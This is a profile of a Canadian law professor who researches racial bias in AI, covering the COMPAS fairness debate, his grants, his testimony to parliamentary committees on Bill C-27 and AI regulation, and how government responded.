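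He also argues that a risk score based on group data threatens an offender's right to an individualised sentence. The Wisconsin Supreme Court considered this objection in *State v. Loomis* (2016), a challenge to a risk tool called COMPAS. The court acknowledged that COMPAS used group data but upheld the sentence. The objection also applies to judges who predict reoffending from experience, because they too are generalising from other people.

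It is unclear how much Canadian courts rely on AI for this. Christian wrote in his column that they were increasingly using algorithmic tools, but three weeks later *Harnessing the Power of AI Technology* (Silver and Christian, 2020) described the use of AI in Canadian criminal justice as limited. The tools in *Ewert* did not use AI.

The evidence of racial bias comes mainly from "Machine Bias", the 2016 ProPublica investigation that Christian says changed his career. It compared the COMPAS scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the next two years. Of the defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45 percent of those who were Black (805 of 1,795) as medium or high risk, compared with 23 percent of those who were white (349 of 1,488).

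Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that a given score indicated about the same risk of reoffending for Black and white defendants. Among those rated medium or high risk, 63 percent of Black defendants and 59 percent of white defendants reoffended. Anthony Flores, Kristin Bechtel and Christopher Lowenkamp reanalysed the data that year and also found no racial bias in how well the scores predicted arrests.

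Both sides had their sums right. They were measuring fairness differently, and the two measures conflict when one group has a higher recorded rate of reoffending. Take two groups of 100 people, in which 50 people reoffend in the first and 25 in the second. Suppose a tool flags 60 percent of the reoffenders in each group, and 60 percent of the people it flags in each group do reoffend:

- In the first group it flags 50 people, 30 correctly and 20 wrongly. The 20 are 40 percent of those who did not reoffend.
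- In the second group it flags 25 people, 15 correctly and 10 wrongly. The 10 are only 13 percent of those who did not reoffend.

A flag is equally reliable in both groups, but people who don't reoffend are three times as likely to be flagged if they are in the first group. To equalize that risk, the tool would have to produce less reliable flags for one group than the other, or catch a smaller share of one group's reoffenders. Several researchers, including Alexandra Chouldechova and Jon Kleinberg, proved that no tool can satisfy all these conditions unless the groups reoffend at the same rate or the predictions are perfect. In Broward County, the recorded reoffending rates were 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants.

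This is a problem for Christian's remedy, because representative data would reproduce the difference in recorded rates and therefore in false alarms. His stronger point is that the records may be wrong. If police arrest Black people more often for the same conduct, some of the difference between 51 and 39 percent reflects policing, and Northpointe's test has the same flaw because it counts arrests too. But unequal policing has to be shown for each place and type of crime. The Law Commission of Ontario lists the "metrics of fairness" among the questions Canadian policymakers will face. A framework that requires tools to be fair has to specify a metric, which his definition of algorithmic racism does not do.

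Christian also overstated the evidence when he told the Senate committee that his research had consistently shown that AI tools overpredict the risk of Black defendants, often at twice the rate for white defendants. The twofold figure comes from ProPublica's analysis of one tool in one county.

### The grants

The table combines the list in his University of Calgary profile with what he told the Senate committee. The profile gives few roles and no subjects. Amounts are in Canadian dollars, and those for shared grants cover the whole project.

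| Year | Funder | Amount | Role | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Canadian Bar Association, Law for the Future Fund | $16,000 | Not listed | Not listed |
| 2022 | New Frontiers in Research Fund | $250,000 | Co-principal investigator | Not listed |
| 2022 | Canadian Foundation for Legal Research | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| 2023 | Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada | $50,000 | Project leader | Race, gender and privacy in facial recognition |
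| 2023 | National Cybersecurity Consortium | $916,000 | Co-applicant | Not listed |
| By March 2026 | Canadian Race Relations Foundation | Not stated | Researcher | Predictive policing and facial recognition in Edmonton |

The two biggest grants are therefore a poor guide to how much money he has had for research on race. The clearest case of funding for that research is the Privacy Commissioner's $50,000, which paid for the McGill article. In his summary of that project, *Mitigating Race, Gender, and Privacy Impacts of AI Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), Christian also lists a website, an op-ed and podcasts, and says he developed guidelines for businesses and public bodies.

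He told the senators that he had "not really been successful" in getting money for this research from the three main federal research agencies. Those agencies jointly run the fund behind his New Frontiers grant through the Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council, which had also supported his doctorate. The grant would contradict his statement only if the project was about racial bias, and the profile doesn't give its subject.

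### Police cameras in Edmonton

The Race Relations Foundation grant funds a project that Christian said in March 2026 he was about to start. The project covers predictive policing, in which software forecasts where crime will happen, and an Edmonton Police Service pilot of facial recognition in officers' body cameras.

Christian is concerned that predictive policing software learns where police have been. If two neighbourhoods have the same amount of crime but officers patrol one twice as much, they will probably record more offences there. Software trained on those records sends officers back to that neighbourhood, and the new records seem to confirm its forecast.

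The cameras may also produce false matches, and officers have less time to check them because they may act on an alert in the street. Christian told the senators that the police had launched the pilot without conducting a privacy impact assessment, which appears to be inaccurate. The Associated Press reported in December 2025 that Alberta's privacy commissioner had received an assessment on the day the police announced the pilot, and that her office was still reviewing it.

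## Testimony to legislators and his present role

Before testifying about AI, Christian told the House of Commons immigration committee in November 2020 that he was concerned about how often Canada refused study permits to Africans, especially at its visa office in Nairobi. He reminded members of this when he returned in February 2022 as president of the African Scholars Initiative, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca, a website that republishes parliamentary records. On 22 March 2022 he appeared at the opening hearing of the committee's next study, on whether immigration decisions differed by race and region. The University of Calgary's *Professor to appear before Standing Committee on Citizenship and Immigration* (2022) lists other subjects of the study, including how officers judge whether a couple's relationship is genuine.

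After hearing from 29 witnesses, the House of Commons committee agreed in its November 2022 report, *Promoting Fairness in Canadian Immigration Decisions*, that acceptance rates were consistently lower for students applying from African countries. Witnesses argued that such differences can amount to systemic racism. The rates alone can't settle that, because applicants from different countries may also differ in their savings or documents.

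Chinook, a tool the immigration department built on Microsoft Excel in 2018, was part of the controversy over refusals. It copies applicants' details from the department's main case system into a spreadsheet, so an officer can work through many applications on one screen. The officer makes the decision and can choose the reasons for a refusal from stock wording. The department has said Chinook contains no AI and makes no decisions.

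If so, Chinook falls outside Christian's definition of algorithmic racism, which covers AI tools. It could still make a biased decision harder to detect, since a student who receives stock reasons can't tell how closely the officer read the file. In April 2022 a member of Parliament asked the government whether it kept officers' Chinook notes and why it didn't tell applicants which software it used (openparliament.ca, 2022). The question listed six visa offices that did not use Chinook. Comparing refusals at offices with and without Chinook could have helped show whether it made a difference, but only one of the six, Algiers, was in Africa.

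### Bill C-27

Bill C-27 contained the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which would have been Canada's first general law on AI. On 1 March 2024 Christian wrote to the House industry committee, which was studying the bill. In the letter, *Bill C-27, Artificial Intelligence Technology and Racial Bias* (2024), he described his research on racial bias and urged members to take up the issue. He later wrote in Policy Options (2025), a Canadian policy magazine, that he had watched every hearing hoping for a serious discussion of racial bias, and that his letter had made no difference.

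His complaint is only partly right. The bill did not use the words "racial bias", but it defined "biased output" as output that treats people adversely, without justification, on a ground prohibited by the *Canadian Human Rights Act*, such as race, colour, or national or ethnic origin. Anyone responsible for a "high-impact" AI system would have had to identify and reduce the risk of such output.

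Christian also told the Standing Senate Committee on Social Affairs, Science and Technology in 2026 that the bill had gone through committee without "a single mention of racial bias". That is wrong. According to openparliament.ca, the journalist Erica Ifill told the industry committee that racial bias was a problem for AI systems, especially in criminal justice. His article's claim that there was no serious discussion is easier to defend.

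According to openparliament.ca, Ifill objected that the bill defined harm as physical or psychological harm, property damage, or economic loss to an individual. She thought this definition was inadequate for harm that affects whole communities. It also left out loss of liberty, so someone jailed because of a false face match would have had to describe this as psychological harm or lost wages.

The bill's exclusion of federal government institutions was an even bigger gap for Christian's purposes, and adding the words "racial bias" would not have closed it. The border agency, the immigration department and the federal prison service would all have been exempt, although companies selling them software might not have been.

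The drafting process had also drawn criticism. *AI Oversight, Accountability and Protecting Human Rights* (2023), a commentary from The Dais, a Toronto policy institute, noted that the government had held no public consultation on the bill. The bill lapsed in January 2025 when Parliament was prorogued.

### The task force

On 26 September 2025, the government launched an AI Strategy Task Force with 27 members, none of whom appeared to be Black. When Christian asked the office of Evan Solomon, the minister for AI, about this, it replied that it had "not received confirmation" that any member identified as Black. He then posted a composite of the members' portraits on LinkedIn, where it drew nearly 1,200 reactions.

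He also helped draft an open letter to Solomon and Prime Minister Mark Carney, which 60 people signed. The signatories wrote that Black Canadians suffer some of the greatest harms from AI bias, and called for the appointment of Black Canadians with relevant expertise, according to the podcast Verdicts and Voices.

They sent the letter on 15 October. The same day, the government added a 28th member, a Black law student, according to *A clear act of tokenism*, a report in the Canadian Bar Association's National Magazine. The phrase in the title is Christian's. In Policy Options, he wrote that the student was not the issue and that the timing suggested a reaction to criticism. He also wrote there that the student's background did not reflect "substantive expertise" in AI, but he later told the senators that the student had no background in AI at all.

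It is unclear what prompted the appointment. The letter may have done so, since a government can add a name to a web page within a day, but his inquiry and the LinkedIn post had also come before the appointment. No formal reply to the letter is known.

Christian gave two reasons for wanting Black members: people who have experienced biased systems know what is at stake, and Canada has Black experts whom the government passed over. The student's appointment might have addressed the first concern but not the second.

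Christian boycotted the task force's consultation, which closed on 31 October, saying he would not lend moral legitimacy to the task force's membership. The government received more than 11,000 submissions, so it could easily do without his, and the boycott made the strategy's drafters less likely to read his specific proposals. He presented those to the Senate five months later.

### What he asked the Senate for

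Christian opened his testimony on 25 March 2026 with the case of Randal Reid, a Black man whom police in Atlanta arrested in late 2022 over the theft of luxury handbags in Louisiana. Facial recognition software had matched his face to a suspect's. Reid, who had never been to Louisiana, spent six days in detention.

Christian made three recommendations:

- Canada should take a precautionary approach to AI in high-risk settings, where errors are severe and would further marginalise communities that already suffer most from them.
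- Systems known to have different error rates for different races should go through a rigorous impact assessment before anyone deploys them.
- People should have a right to know when public bodies use AI in decisions about them, to understand how those bodies reached the decisions, and to challenge them.

Christian distinguished high-risk from low-risk software by how it is used. He said the software that unlocks his phone can do little damage compared with software that police or prisons use. When a senator asked what a law should require of designers, he said they should have to account for the overrepresentation of minorities in historical data and disclose how they had done so.

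On the right to know, he described several layers of secrecy. Developers don't fully understand how their systems reach a result, companies protect what they do know as proprietary, and government departments often don't disclose that they use the systems. The last is the easiest to remove, since a department can disclose that it used a program without explaining how it works or revealing a trade secret.

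Federal departments are already subject to rules similar to the second and third recommendations. A Treasury Board directive requires them to assess the impact of automated decision systems before using them, notify the people affected and offer those people a way to challenge the result. But the directive is government policy, not a statute, and does not bind municipal police, so Christian's proposals would matter most for forces such as Edmonton's.

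### Strict liability

Strict liability, legal responsibility for harm without proof of fault, came up only during questions. Senator Marilou McPhedran asked the witnesses to choose one first step. Christian said it was hard to choose, then argued for strict liability in high-risk settings. When she pressed him later, he agreed that a liability regime should come first in those settings. He wanted it to cover both developers and the organisations that use their systems.

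Christian argued that AI systems change after release. Developers may act in good faith and test a tool carefully, he said, but it keeps learning from data once in use and may start to behave in ways nobody foresaw during design. A developer who is liable for the results has a reason to keep monitoring the tool.

This is true of systems that keep learning in use, but many don't. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had told the same committee a month earlier that developers can freeze a chatbot's weights (the numbers it learns in training) and then measure its biases, which he thought was hard to do with a person. Face-matching programs and risk scores that don't change in use can be tested the same way.

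But even a fixed program can perform differently in new conditions. Suppose a company tests a face-matching program on clear photos and finds one false match in 100,000 comparisons. A police force then uses the same program on blurry security footage, and the rate rises to one in 10,000. Christian's case for monitoring would be stronger if he included this kind of change.

Someone arrested because of one of those matches could sue the company for negligence, but he would have to prove that the company had been careless, and it could cite its tests in response. Under strict liability, he would only have to prove that the program's match caused his arrest and that he suffered harm. This would be an advantage against a company that keeps its methods secret.

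Critics often object that strict liability makes developers pay for mistakes they can't control. In the example, the police chose the footage, and an officer could have checked the suspect's alibi before the arrest. Christian would hold both the user and the developer liable, but a court would still have to decide how much each should pay. Critics also argue that the cost of insurance discourages innovation and drives out small companies. A vendor with enough bargaining power might make the police agree to cover its losses, leaving taxpayers to pay. Christian did not address these objections in his brief answers. The innovation argument is weakest for the uses he has in mind, because a vendor that can't afford to compensate people for wrongful arrests probably shouldn't sell software that leads to them.

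Proving causation is a more serious problem, especially for risk assessment. Reid could show that he was not the thief, but a prisoner denied parole after a high risk score can't show that he would not have reoffended, and it may be impossible to tell whether a fairer tool would have scored him lower. Strict liability therefore fits facial recognition much better than the risk assessment tools in Christian's other main study.

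The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which member countries must apply from 9 December 2026, makes manufacturers liable for defective software even if they were not at fault. Courts may take into account a product's ability to keep learning after its release. But the injured person still has to prove a defect, and discrimination alone does not count as damage, so Christian would need a broader rule.

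Senator Rodger Cuzner asked whether Reid had received damages and whether the software company had been liable. Christian replied that people wrongly arrested in such cases had sued police departments, some of which had settled, but that no court had ordered a technology company to pay. He thought the police were unlikely to sue their suppliers. He said companies such as Clearview AI had let police try the software for free, and compared this to a crack dealer's free first sample. The comparison, though crude, supports his point that developers should owe a legal duty to the people their products harm, since their customers may never complain.

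### Jason Lewis's disagreement

The other witness on the panel, Jason Lewis, leads Abundant Intelligences, an Indigenous-led research project on AI. He supported a liability regime but rejected Christian's assumption that developers act in good faith. He said companies had not changed their practices even after critics showed them that their systems were biased and trained on stolen data.

Lewis overstated this. Some companies did reduce their error rates after researchers publicly named them in the *Gender Shades* audit, which suggests that outside pressure mattered more than good intentions.

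The disagreement matters little for strict liability, since a court would not ask about a developer's intentions, but it matters more for what else a law should contain. Impact assessments should help developers who mean well and lack information. If developers know about the problems and ignore them, regulators need to inspect the data themselves. Lewis wanted to know whether developers had permission to use Indigenous communities' data and who had validated it. He also suggested that computer scientists, like civil engineers, should have to earn a professional certification.

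### What the committee and the government took up

In an interim report published in June 2026, the Senate of Canada committee called for a comprehensive legal framework for AI, guided by the precautionary principle, with risk-based testing before deployment and an independent regulator. The principle comes from environmental law, the field of Christian's doctorate, and means that governments should not wait for full scientific certainty before acting on a risk of serious or irreversible harm.

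This is close to his first two recommendations, and the committee quoted him on precaution, biased data and government secrecy. But the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio had also urged precaution, and other witnesses had asked for testing before deployment, so Christian can't take sole credit. The committee did not specify that tests should compare error rates by race.

It wanted the government to modernise the *Privacy Act* and the *Access to Information Act*, but it did not recommend strict liability or a right to know about and challenge AI decisions. It mentioned liability only as one of the approaches witnesses had suggested, with medical devices and trucking as possible models. Its final report is due by the end of December 2026, and it has named the effects of AI on marginalised groups as a subject for further work.

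The Government of Canada published *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* on 4 June 2026. In it, Solomon's department acknowledged "considerable evidence" that AI harms fall disproportionately on equity-seeking groups. It promised to address the barriers that racialized communities face and to update laws to protect vulnerable groups from algorithmic bias. That goes further than Christian might have expected from a minister who had said that Canada would stop "over-indexing on warnings and regulation".

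The specific measures are weaker. The government plans a certification programme to help people identify trustworthy products, which is different from requiring an assessment before the police can use one. Its plans for transparency include watermarks on AI-generated content, but a refugee would not learn from a watermark that an official had used software to compare her photo. The government also promises human oversight of important decisions in the public service. Its plan for protecting Canadians does not include strict liability for developers.

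On 16 April 2026, Christian spoke in Geneva to the UN Permanent Forum on People of African Descent, which advises the Human Rights Council. According to the University of Calgary's *Expert warns AI may reinforce racial injustices* (2026), he said Black communities were largely excluded from developing and governing AI systems, although the systems affected them most. He urged Canada to use AI to correct past injustices instead of repeating them. The forum can make recommendations but can't compel Canada to follow them.

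### His position at Calgary

Christian's University of Calgary profile lists him as an associate professor and University Excellence Research Chair in AI and Law. The Senate transcript quotes him as saying that he received the promotion and the chair in "2014", five years before he joined the university. He probably meant 2024. *Law professor tackles racial bias in AI facial recognition technology* (Saini, 2023), an article in the university's student newspaper, shows that he was still an assistant professor on 22 September 2023. He held both current titles by November 2025.

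He also sits on the boards of the Canadian Legal Information Institute (CanLII), a non-profit that publishes court decisions and legislation free online, and of Lexum, which CanLII owns. He received an Alberta Newcomer Recognition Award from the provincial government in 2023, and the *Calgary Herald* named him one of its 20 "Compelling Calgarians" in 2024.

Besides his research on race, the profile lists current projects on the environmental impact of AI and on what happens to lawyers' monopoly on legal work when people can get legal help from a machine.
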